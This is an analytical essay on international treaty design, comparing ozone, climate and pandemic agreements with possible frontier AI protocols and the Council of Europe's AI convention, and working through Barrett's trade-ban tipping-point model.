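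The annex was due in May 2026. Negotiators missed that date, and on 13 November 2026 they ended another two weeks of talks without a final text. They now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the treaty, quotes the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, telling delegates, "The deadline is not May. The deadline is the next pandemic". It also lists further rounds of talks in January, February and March.

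This arrangement keeps even the agreed parts of the treaty out of force, but there is a good reason for it. Developing countries could expect wealthy states to lose interest in sharing vaccines once they had secured the sharing of samples. The fate of the Basel liability protocol supports that suspicion. Holding back the whole treaty protects the weaker side's bargaining power.

### Do loose beginnings lead to deep cooperation?

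Some scholars have compared many treaties to test what its critics call the transformational model, the idea that states that join a soft, inclusive agreement will come to want a stronger one because they keep talking and learning together. The best-known critique of the model is *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design: Triumph of Hope or Experience?* (2000) by George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom.

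*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) scored the fifty multilateral environmental agreements in a UN register that were in force and that the United States had signed. The score measured "depth of cooperation", meaning how far the parties' behaviour had changed between signature and the latest published accounts. Fourteen agreements fitted the transformational model when they were signed. They were open to nearly all states, had soft duties with few if any targets, required near-unanimity for decisions, and relied on persuasion instead of penalties. Seven others began with strong enforcement among a smaller group, which then admitted more members.

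The median small-group agreement was 53% deeper than the median transformational one, and nearly a third of the fourteen transformational agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the number of members. The small groups also grew despite their strictness, with membership rising by an average of 308%. Across all fifty agreements, depth and the strength of enforcement were closely correlated, at 0.74.

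The result deserves to be taken seriously, but it is weaker than it looks. Downs calls the depth scale "relatively crude", so it is hard to know what 53% more depth means. The score also credits a treaty with every change that followed its signing, yet Downs himself argues that new technology and changing prices move governments more than discussion does. His example is the North Sea ban on oil-based drilling fluids, which became much easier once companies had developed water-based ones. If he is right, part of what the study counts as depth has little to do with how the treaties began. The sample also leaves out treaties that never entered into force, including strict ones that failed at ratification, which probably biases the result in favour of strictness. Finally, a framework convention with a protocol already in draft, as for ozone, differs from a soft treaty with no plan to go further,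 but both could meet the four criteria.

His argument about the harm of waiting does not depend on the scale. He suggests that if France and Germany had insisted on including Britain from the start, European integration would have begun with something much weaker and moved more slowly. He thought it was right for the landmine treaty to go ahead without Russia, China, India and Pakistan, because many signatories had mines in their own soil and would gain from a ban among themselves. But he thought developing countries would achieve almost nothing by agreeing not to research missile defences, because they were not doing that research. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers falls between these cases. It would not restrain the most advanced arsenals, but it could matter more as cheaper systems spread to smaller armies.

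Bodansky and Diringer defend the gradual path, arguing that few international regimes appear fully formed and that most grow as states come to trust them. The European Court of Human Rights had issued only nine judgments by 1970, but by 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 a year. World trade rules began in 1947 as a provisional agreement with no organisation behind it, and by 1994 governments had built them into the World Trade Organization, with binding rulings on disputes. But Bodansky and Diringer mostly chose regimes known to have grown, so their examples cannot show how many others stayed weak. They acknowledge that there is "nothing inevitable" about such growth and that regimes sometimes go backwards.

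Both sides use the trade rules as evidence. Downs points out that governments often broke the early rules, because a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and that they accepted deeper commitments in 1994 only together with stronger enforcement. This is compatible with what Bodansky and Diringer say, since a weak agreement did grow into a strong one, though it took 47 years and a change in enforcement.

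Much of the disagreement is about whether strict rules drive states away. In 1996 Downs and two colleagues wrote that the Mediterranean anti-pollution plan won consensus by dropping any meaningful restrictions. Bernauer quotes this passage in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* to illustrate the trade-off between strict rules and participation. Because the Mediterranean convention had protocols from the start, the example also suggests that the number of protocols is a poor measure of success.

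Statistical studies give mixed evidence on whether demanding treaties deter ratification. Gabriele Spilker and Vally Koubi examined how 162 countries responded to 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000, and found that "hard" treaties, with precise duties, strong monitoring and formal ways to settle disputes, deterred ratification. So did national rules requiring the legislature to approve a treaty by more than a simple majority. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, separated the treaty features and found that only specific duties reduced participation. Monitoring and enforcement did not, financial or technical assistance increased participation substantially, and procedures for settling disputes tended to increase it too. Precise duties may therefore account for most of the deterrent effect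 that Spilker and Koubi found. A framework without numerical targets may well attract more members, but omitting inspections probably won't help.

Theory does not settle the matter either. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models states that contribute to a shared benefit such as a stable climate. In the model, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones. This result contradicts the lesson usually drawn from Downs, but it depends on agreements being short-lived, and most framework conventions have no end date.

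### The selection problem

All these comparisons are difficult because governments do not choose treaty designs at random. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states design institutions to solve particular problems, so differences in design reflect differences in the problems.

Mitchell's *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2006) explains why it is hard to tell how much a treaty's design contributes to its success. A limited number of factories made the CFCs covered by the Montreal Protocol, while millions of people could smuggle the rare animals covered by the convention on trade in endangered species. That difference affects how well states comply, and it also affected the enforcement rules that negotiators wrote. An observer who sees that one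 treaty worked better therefore cannot easily say whether the rules or the number of people involved made the difference. If the problem completely determined the design, no comparison could isolate the design's effect. Mitchell doubts that it does, since negotiators facing similar problems make different choices. He recommends comparing treaties on nearly identical problems, such as the eight multilateral agreements on tuna fishing in the high seas.

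The bias probably makes framework conventions look worse than they are. Governments tend to settle for a bare framework when they are deadlocked, so the loose treaties in a sample like Downs's will include a large share of the hardest problems, and that difficulty may explain their slow progress. Small, strict agreements have an easier start because their first members already agree. The data Downs reports don't show how much of the 53% gap the bias explains.

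A rough version of Mitchell's test is possible inside a single framework, where the institutions and most of the members stay the same and only the subject changes. Parties to the air pollution convention agreed on a 30% cut in sulphur in 1985, but three years later they agreed only to a freeze on nitrogen oxides, which come from millions of cars as well as from power stations. Parties to the weapons convention banned blinding lasers in October 1995 and declined to ban landmines seven months later. In both cases, the strictness of the result depended on the subject, even within the same framework.

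The Ottawa treaty, negotiated outside the framework, took fourteen months from the first conference to signature. The governments that took part could move quickly because they already wanted a ban, and the states that had blocked one in Geneva mostly stayed away. Small, strict agreements score well in Downs's sample for the same reason, so Ottawa's speed alone doesn't show that leaving the framework works better.

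## What makes states take the second step

The governments that signed the Ottawa landmine treaty already wanted a ban, so they needed no further reason to join. It is harder to get states to join a protocol that protects something shared, such as the ozone layer, because each state pays the whole cost of its own cuts while every state benefits, including those that cut nothing. No world government can make a state join, and a state that gives proper notice can usually leave. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) that such a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its terms must give each state its own reasons to join and to stay.

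### Ten states and a trade ban

Suppose ten identical states are considering a treaty. Each state that joins spends 5 units and gives every state, member or not, a benefit of 1. A state that joins gets back only 1 of the 5 it spends, so joining leaves it 4 worse off whatever the others do. Yet if all ten joined, each would receive 10 and be better off by 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each state's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than if all had joined.

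If the treaty also bans trade between members and outsiders, each side of every such pair loses 1. When *k* other states are already inside, an outsider gains *k* from the members' efforts and loses *k* in trade with them, for a total of 0. If it joins, it gains *k* + 1, loses 5 through its own effort and loses 9 − *k* in trade with the remaining outsiders, for a total of 2*k* − 13.

| Others inside (*k*) | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
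|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

Without the ban, a state always gets 4 more by staying out than by joining. With the ban, a state loses 1 by joining if six others are in and gains 1 if seven are. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give a general formula for this tipping point. It is half the number of other states, plus the net cost of joining divided by twice the trade loss per partner. Here that is 4.5 + 2, or 6.5.

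The ban turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what most of the others do. The treaty is stable only with no members or ten members. A treaty with seven members would collapse, because each member would have only six others and would gain 1 by leaving. A treaty with eight members would grow to ten.

But the ban does not help bring in the first eight states, and the first to join alone would lose 13. A harsher ban that raised the trade loss per pair from 1 to 2 would lower the tipping point from 6.5 to 5.5, but no ban could lower it below 4.5, because outsiders can still trade with one another. A state that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining will therefore stay out. If the trade loss per pair were less than about 0.45, joining would never be worthwhile, even for the last state outside.

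A participation threshold makes it safe to ratify early. If the treaty takes effect only when eight states have ratified, then with seven or fewer there is no ban and no state loses anything. With eight, every member gains 1, and the last two states then join because they do better inside the treaty than outside it.

A threshold works less well without a ban. If negotiators set it at six of the ten states, the six members would each gain 1 while the four outsiders each gained 6, so every state would rather be an outsider. If they set it at ten, any one state could hold up the treaty.

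Barrett and Dannenberg tested a similar game with 600 students in groups of five at two German universities. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to contributions. In another, the link needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to contribute. When trade was worth relatively little, all twenty groups in the single-vote version tried the link, but fewer than half managed to coordinate. Under the majority rule, only three-quarters tried it, and they succeeded. That success was partly built in, because the rules forced the majority to contribute. The students also knew one another's exact payoffs, while governments have to guess. Still, the experiment shows that a threshold can keep some groups from starting.

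### The Montreal trade measures

The Montreal Protocol had both a threshold and a ban. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes the ban as covering trade between parties and non-parties in ozone-depleting substances and in products that contain them. The negotiators also planned to ban products made with these substances but not containing them, but experts found that impracticable and the parties never adopted it. According to Barrett, the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough.

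Threats to ban trade often fail because a ban also hurts the states that impose it. The ozone parties had a reason to carry out their threat. If they had cut their own production and kept trading freely, factories outside the treaty would have supplied the market instead, a shift economists call leakage. Leakage usually discourages states from acting alone, but Barrett points out that it also made the threat credible, since members would protect their own cuts by closing their markets.

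The refrigerant market open to non-members shrank with every new member, until staying out made little sense, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Barrett and Dannenberg cite some statistical support for this from a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that early ratification by some countries caused others to ratify.

The ban also helped with compliance. A state that ignores all its duties is in much the same position as one that never joined, so a penalty strong enough to keep states in will usually deter cheating too. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties signaled that they might restrict its trade, and this worked.

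Threats alone would have been unfair to poorer countries that had done little to cause the damage. India, which planned to expand its production and use of CFCs, resisted joining at first. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the Multilateral Fund by July 2007, and Barrett argues that these payments made the sanctions legitimate. The money also gave countries another reason to join, so it is hard to tell how much the trade ban contributed to the near-universal membership.

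Shepherd's *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (2014) notes that the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste, like the ozone treaty, restrict trade with non-parties. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an Institute of Directors commentary by Barrett and others, adds the Kigali Amendment and the treaty against oil pollution from ships as examples. Coastal states can turn away tankers that break the shipping rules, so tanker owners want to meet the standard once enough ports require it. More than 99% of oil shipped by sea now travels in ships that meet it.

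World trade law may be an obstacle. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's trade ban probably breaks the rule against discriminating between trading partners. No government had brought a complaint by the time of his 2000 article, perhaps because nearly all of them belong to the treaty.

### Costs and benefits under Montreal and Kyoto

The ten-state example assumes that every state has the same costs, but in the ozone case the largest user had much more to gain than most. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, first published in 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019) compared what the United States could expect from the two protocols. His figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency for Montreal and from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

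| Effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with all parties complying | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal's cuts, by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto, with all parties complying | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto's cuts, by the United States alone | 0 | 325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter. Most of the Montreal benefit comes from skin cancer. The agency projected more than five million American deaths by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs.

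On these numbers the United States would have gained by cutting its use of ozone-depleting chemicals alone, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It still had a good reason to want a treaty. Without controls, the agency expected the world to lose 50% of its ozone by 2100. If only the United States made cuts, the loss would still be 49%, because other countries' use was growing. Under the Protocol it would be 1.2%. Acting alone would have delayed the loss, with most of the benefit coming in the earlier decades.

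At least one major state had reason to go first, and its size brought the others closer to the tipping point. Some others, notably the European governments, needed persuading, and developing countries wanted money.

Kyoto gave the United States, the most important state, the opposite incentive. The United States stood to lose about $313 billion even if every party complied, so no threshold could have made joining safe. States that stayed out also lost no trade because, in the terms of the ten-state example, Kyoto had a threshold but no ban.

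Sunstein says that the estimates depend on disputed assumptions, and argues only that American officials saw the two treaties in roughly this way at the time. That claim is well supported for ozone. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped end a dispute inside the Reagan administration, and in 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask for strong controls. The Kyoto figures are less certain. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of the American cost range from $91 billion, if countries could trade emission permits worldwide, to $852 billion, if they could not trade effectively. A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to future harm, would raise the estimated benefits considerably.

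The $12 billion also measures the benefit of Kyoto itself, which Nordhaus and Boyer expected to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. They put total worldwide climate damage at around $4 trillion. A treaty that included China and India might have looked much better to the United States, but it would have been much harder to negotiate. Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein's 2008 version of the article, objected that it plays down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis. The first objection is fair, and Barrett similarly calls the starting conditions for ozone "unusually favourable".

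The Montreal trade ban would have been hard to copy for climate. Nearly every product causes some emissions, so members would have to ban or tax a large share of world trade. Barrett points out that two identical goods from one country can have very different emissions, depending on how the factory's electricity was made. Nordhaus later proposed a "climate club" whose members would put a simple tariff on imports from outsiders. His calculations assume that outsiders have agreed not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg find that without that promise the tipping point is higher, and in some cases disappears.

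### Wide and shallow, or small and deep

A framework convention is the usual way to begin with many members and few obligations. Barrett noted that in 2008 only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia were outside the climate convention, and that compliance was perfect because the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. But strengthening a treaty's demands gives some states a reason to leave, and strengthening its penalties gives members a reason to weaken its demands.

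Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, explain why a deep treaty tends to exclude states. When every member gets the same deal, the deal must satisfy the most reluctant one. Suppose nine states would each join for $1 million and a tenth would join for $10 million. A uniform offer that brings in all ten costs $100 million, while separate offers cost $19 million and leaving the tenth state out costs $9 million. The founders will often leave it out, or keep the common text shallow and strike a separate bargain with the difficult state. The nuclear non-proliferation system takes the second approach, combining a treaty with American security guarantees to particular allies.

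Barrett defends the wide approach for problems such as climate change, where the total cost of a solution falls as more states help. In these cases, a modest treaty that includes everyone can do more than a strict one among a few. The comparative evidence that Downs collected favoured small groups, though with the biases already described. Downs also cautions against reading too much into friendly beginnings. Young organisations such as the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum tend to start with statements of principle that nobody gains by breaking. Their members don't need enforcement at that stage, but probably will when they agree on something costly.

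In the ten-state example, the tipping point is eight committed states, which is enough to attract the other two. With only seven, the members will lose money and gradually leave, however sincere they are. Real states differ in size, so the group has to account for enough of the activity that the treaty controls, and many small members do not make up for a missing large one.

Starting wide also risks drawing in governments that dislike strict rules, because membership in the framework requires little of them and gives them a say in what comes next. Victor (2000), a political scientist who studied compliance with environmental treaties, found this problem even in the ozone regime. The parties agreed on the cuts first and on the procedure for breaches later, when states that feared strict enforcement would accept only a weak one. That procedure could handle minor violations, but serious cases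 depended on sanctions from outside it.

Negotiators can reduce the risk by letting willing states adopt a protocol without the rest, and by settling enforcement at the same time as the limits. This helps only when the protocol can work without the reluctant states. Saudi Arabia can block a text at a climate conference, but a protocol on coal-fired power could work reasonably well without it, though not without China.

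### Which of these conditions AI meets

The concentrated supply of advanced chips is the condition that most favours a binding protocol on AI. Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of specialised chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. A group of states that controlled this supply could sell chips only to members, much as the ozone parties threatened to close their markets. They would have the same motive as the ozone parties to carry out the threat, because limits on their own developers would achieve little if the work moved to data centres abroad.

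The comparison has weak points. CFCs caused the damage themselves, while the same AI chips also run hospital software and weather forecasts, so withholding them would hurt both sides more. The United States has also restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, though the policy has changed several times. A government cannot threaten a penalty that it already imposes, but it could offer to lift the restriction for states that join. A ban also gives outsiders a reason to build their own chip industries, so it would probably weaken over time. Taiwan is a further complication because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it could not simply sign a United Nations treaty.

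The small number of frontier developers also helps. Most are in the United States and China. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. Barrett stresses that a prisoner's dilemma between two players is much easier to solve than one among three or more. With two states, each can accept limits on the condition that the other keeps them. In a larger group, punishing one cheat by abandoning the limits also harms everyone who complied. A treaty that took effect only when both the United States and China had ratified it would protect each from having to restrain itself alone.

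It would not protect against secret cheating or a third country catching up. Finke considers a state outside the treaty that buys enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice. Leaving the Montreal Protocol takes far longer. A short notice period makes an AI treaty easier to sign but less reliable.

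Military and commercial rivalry does more damage. The armed forces used some ozone-depleting chemicals, such as halons in fire extinguishers, but no government expected to lose a war for lack of them. In the ten-state example, suppose each outsider also gains an advantage worth 1 over every member, and each member loses 1 to every outsider. Joining now changes a state's payoff by 2*k* − 22. Even when all nine others are inside, joining leaves a state worse off by 4, so there is no longer a tipping point, although all ten would still be better off by 5 if they all joined. Doubling the cost of the trade ban would restore the tipping point, but states would gain from joining only once eight others were in. Harsher penalties are also less believable, and Barrett finds that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains, because stopping free riders then takes the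 harshest penalties.

Governments also disagree about how large the risk from frontier AI is. Finke assumes that states negotiating a limit would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when many accepted international inspections they would otherwise have found intrusive. He supports this with a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI figures in the United States and China, but researchers' signatures are weak evidence of what governments believe. In the ozone case, officials could compare projected deaths at home with the cost of preventing them, and the Council of Economic Advisers endorsed the comparison. Governments have no equally accepted figure for AI.

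If the most serious warnings about AI are right, the leading states are in danger too, which should give them a reason of their own to act. For ozone, the American calculation showed substantial gains from cutting alone. But a country that stopped training frontier models alone, with a rival about seven months behind, might delay the danger by only that long, and would give up its lead.

The lack of a substitute is probably the hardest problem to solve. DuPont could accept limits on CFCs because it expected to sell the replacements. A company barred from training a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell. Finke points out that a cap on computing power would leave developers free to improve their data and algorithms, which makes the cap less burdensome but also less effective.

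How hard it is to get states to join depends on the rule. Governments could require safety tests before release, or keep people in charge of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, without asking companies to give up a whole product. These rules would be less of a burden, so a smaller penalty for staying out could be enough to bring states in.

### What a framework can change

A framework convention can help most with the dispute over risk. Its parties could commission regular assessments, agree on how to measure a model's capabilities and require developers to report serious incidents. Shared evidence might raise governments' estimates of the danger, as it did for acid rain in Europe. It might also lower them, in which case a protocol would rightly become less likely.

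A framework convention can also prepare the conditions for coordination. Barrett (2016) argues that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, and advises negotiators to rely on coordination. The drafters of a framework for AI could allow protocols to restrict trade with outsiders, and could require that each protocol take effect only once the states with most of the frontier computing power have joined. They could set up a fund that gives countries without frontier developers access to useful systems in return for joining. They could also create a body to inspect data centres, which would reduce the fear of cheating if the United States and China let the inspectors in.

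None of this removes the rivalry between those two governments or gives AI companies a substitute to sell. A clause that permits trade restrictions also cannot make members use them against an important customer.

Delay also weakens the chip supply as a means of pressure. Most of the older frameworks had no protocol for years after signing, and ratification took more years. If China and others learn to make enough advanced chips in that time, the best means of enforcing a protocol could be gone by the time a framework signed now has one.

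## The Council of Europe convention on AI

A framework convention on AI already exists, though it does not yet bind anyone. The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Its supporters describe it as the first binding international treaty on AI. Attaching protocols on frontier AI to it would save governments the years it takes to negotiate a new framework, but the treaty is poorly suited to this because of what its drafters left out and who can join.

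### Compared with the Vienna Convention

| | Vienna Convention, 1985 | AI convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Protect people and the environment from damage to the ozone layer | Keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Main duty | Take "appropriate measures" and cooperate on research | "Adopt or maintain" measures under a list of principles |
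| Conference of the Parties | Meets at regular intervals | Meets when called |
| Protocols | The Conference may adopt them | No article |
| Amendments | Three-quarters vote, binding on states that ratify | Every party must accept |
| Who may join | Any state | Council members, eleven other states that took part in the talks, and the EU; others by invitation |
| Entry into force | 20 ratifications | 5, including 3 Council members |
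| Withdrawal | After four years, with a year's notice | At any time, with about three months' notice |

The Council of Europe's treaty text (2024) has a much wider aim than the Vienna Convention, which dealt with one physical harm. It aims to keep everything people do with an AI system, from design to retirement, "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) adds that the treaty is not meant to regulate AI technology as such or to create new human rights. Instead, the treaty requires governments to respect duties they already have, such as the duty not to discriminate, when AI is involved. A later protocol would have to fit this aim. Rules on catastrophic risk probably could, since a system that killed people would interfere with the right to life.

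The phrase "adopt or maintain" appears fourteen times in the articles. The drafters chose it so that a government could comply through laws it already has. The drafters also accept measures that are not laws, such as guidance and circulars. Even so, some of the duties are more specific than anything in the Vienna Convention. If a welfare agency uses AI to refuse someone a benefit, for example, that person must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and must have somewhere to complain. Governments must also have rules for managing the risks of AI, including, "where appropriate", tests before a system is first used.

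The Conference of the Parties has no fixed schedule. The Council's Secretary General calls a meeting when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties ask. The Committee of Ministers, the decision-making body of the Council's 46 member states, can also demand one. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. Within two years of joining, each party must report on what it has done. The treaty has no equivalent of the climate convention's review clause, which led to the Kyoto Protocol.

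Any single party can block an amendment. The drafters wanted the text to stay the same for everyone, and they intended this procedure for minor changes and "amending protocols" for major ones. In the Council's usage, an amending protocol rewrites an earlier treaty, whereas the Montreal Protocol left the Vienna Convention unchanged.

### Whether "framework" implies a protocol

Only the preamble hints at later treaties on specific subjects. In it, the parties recognise the convention's "framework character" and note that "further instruments" may supplement it. An earlier Council of Europe draft referred to "further binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors. The final wording is vaguer and does not commit the parties to a binding protocol or rule one out.

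The Conference's tasks include considering whether to supplement or amend the convention. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, suggests that the Conference might adopt protocols itself, but the convention does not give it that power. The Committee of Ministers adopts the Council's treaties and would presumably adopt any protocol to this one.

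The lack of an article on protocols is less of an obstacle than it seems. The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime has no such article either, and it gives its parties almost the same task of considering supplements, but the Council added two protocols to it, in 2003 and 2022. In October 2026 the Council opened a protocol to its 2005 convention on the proceeds of crime for signature. Eight member states and the EU signed it on the first day, according to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol on the Confiscation* (2026).

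The Council could add a protocol on AI whenever enough of its members wanted one, but the convention sets no deadline for considering one and doesn't specify what the first should cover. In practice, "framework" means much the same here as in the Council's 1995 convention on national minorities, a set of objectives that each government pursues at home.

### What the convention covers

Under Article 3, the convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry.

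For all other companies, each state must address the risks but can choose how. When it signs or ratifies, it must file a declaration stating that it will apply the convention's principles and duties to private companies or that it will take "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time. Three parties or signatories had filed one by October 2026. Norway and the EU chose to apply the full rules, which the EU will do through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Ukraine chose other measures.

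Commentators disagree about how much this requires. *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI*, on the political science blog The Loop, presents the treaty as regulating the private sector and giving states two ways to comply. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks this choice makes the treaty not especially binding, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The Loop's reading is closer to the text, because even a state that chooses "other measures" has a binding duty to address the risks. But the drafters accept voluntary measures as a way to do this, so a government could plausibly claim to comply by pointing to promises its AI companies have made. Reiners is therefore probably right about states that do not want to regulate, though they would still have to explain their choice in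 their reports to the Conference.

The convention excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council's founding statute, so the Council could not easily adopt a protocol on military AI even if every party wanted one. States also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law. Because this exemption depends on an activity's purpose, the convention still applies to ordinary police work and to the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses.

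For frontier AI, the exclusion for research matters most. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a model far more capable than any on the market, and the convention would mostly not apply until the model's release. The drafters expect a released system's design and development to comply as well, which gives companies some reason to prepare earlier. But rules that take effect at release come too late if the danger comes from the training itself or from a company's own use of an unreleased model. The text does not define "made available for use", so lawyers could argue about whether internal use counts.

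The convention does not mention frontier models, computing power or dangerous capabilities. Article 16 comes closest to a limit, since it requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party may conclude that it needs neither. The article is about uses, so it would not naturally extend to a limit on how powerful a model a company may train.

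Article 25 of the convention requires the parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", on AI that may significantly affect human rights, including risks that have arisen in research and in private companies. The convention's research exclusion does not remove this duty, so governments could use it to share what they learn about unreleased models.

### How the United States and the EU shaped the text

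Many of these gaps come from bargaining between the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's 27 member states. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had called for a binding instrument that would cover the whole life cycle of AI and apply to everyone involved. A preparatory committee worked on the idea from 2019 to 2021, and a new committee began work on the treaty in 2022. According to Hoxtell, the Commission deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a negotiating mandate that November. The AI Act was still in draft, and the Commission did not want a treaty that conflicted with it.

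The longest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover companies. American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only on governments' use of AI, including work that companies do for governments, because Congress had not settled on an approach to AI and the Biden administration could go no further than existing law allowed. The US, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, therefore wanted the treaty to leave companies out unless a state opted in. The European Commission wanted it to cover companies unless a state opted out. The final text is closer to the American position, but the Commission secured a requirement that every state publicly declare its choice.

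The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI. American officials reasoned that a government that used AI for repression, such as China's, would then be unable to join without accepting limits on it. EU governments regarded security as a matter for each country alone and wanted security uses excluded, as they had insisted in the AI Act. The Americans eventually gave way.

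The Commission and many EU governments preferred a weak text that many states would sign to a strong one that few would. Hoxtell points out that they gave up little, because the AI Act would bind EU countries whatever the treaty required. Campaign groups objected that most of the risks to human rights come from companies. The groups could attend plenary sessions but not drafting group meetings, though they helped secure the Article 16 duty to assess AI's effects on human rights. Far fewer industry representatives attended after the July 2023 draft, because they found little in it to worry them.

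The concession on companies has gained less than its supporters hoped. The United States signed on the first day, but Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. Britain, Canada and Japan have also signed, though none has ratified, so the looser text may still bring in some important states from outside the EU.

### Signatures and ratifications

The convention takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification, if at least three of the five come from Council members. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. Nobody else appears to have ratified it by early December. Nobody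 had ratified it by November 2025, when some web pages claim it entered into force.

The EU is not a member of the Council, so the convention still needs ratification by three members and one other state. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, and none of them has signed separately. If they also leave ratification to the EU, the three members must come from the Council's other 19, of which 15 have signed. San Marino, Andorra, Liechtenstein and Iceland, which have fewer than 600,000 people between them, could bring the convention into force. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's threshold, this one does not depend on each country's share of the regulated activity.

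About thirty months have passed since the Council of Europe adopted its AI convention, as long as governments took to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. The Vienna Convention took 42 months to enter into force, and by that standard the AI convention will not be late until November 2027. But governments are ratifying the AI convention more slowly. Twenty-one months after opening for signature, it had one ratification, compared with seven for the Vienna Convention. However, the AI convention had no protocol under negotiation to give governments a reason to join.

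### Expressive hard law, or a useful minimum

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to a September 2026 summary on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. As a treaty it is hard law in form, but for now it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can present itself as a supporter of human rights in AI, and the broad wording does not force it to change its laws soon. Signing has one legal effect, a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

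Jimoh gives two main reasons why governments have been slow to ratify. First, ratification can require a vote in parliament, legal checks and sometimes new laws. Second, the Conference of the Parties would begin work once the convention was in force, and over time it could develop shared expectations that narrow a government's freedom to regulate while competitors accept no similar limits. The EU could ratify first because it already had the AI Act.

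The first reason probably explains more. A treaty that existing laws can largely satisfy is easy to ratify, but for the same reason ministers have little reason to hurry it to parliament. The Conference is a weaker deterrent because it can only make recommendations, although campaigners and courts could cite them against a government.

Supporters value the convention as a legal minimum. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, says on CAIDP's campaign page *AI Treaty Now* that it provides "a ground level of agreement" on managing the technology. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the convention's principles can guide the interpretation of existing human rights standards. Hoxtell likewise expects national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, to use the convention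 as a benchmark.

This could matter even before the convention enters into force. The European Court's judgments bind all 46 Council members. In a 2008 case against Turkey, *Demir and Baykara*, the Court held that it could consider treaties the state had not ratified. A person challenging an automated welfare decision before the Court could therefore cite the AI convention's rules on information and complaints, though the Court would not have to follow them.

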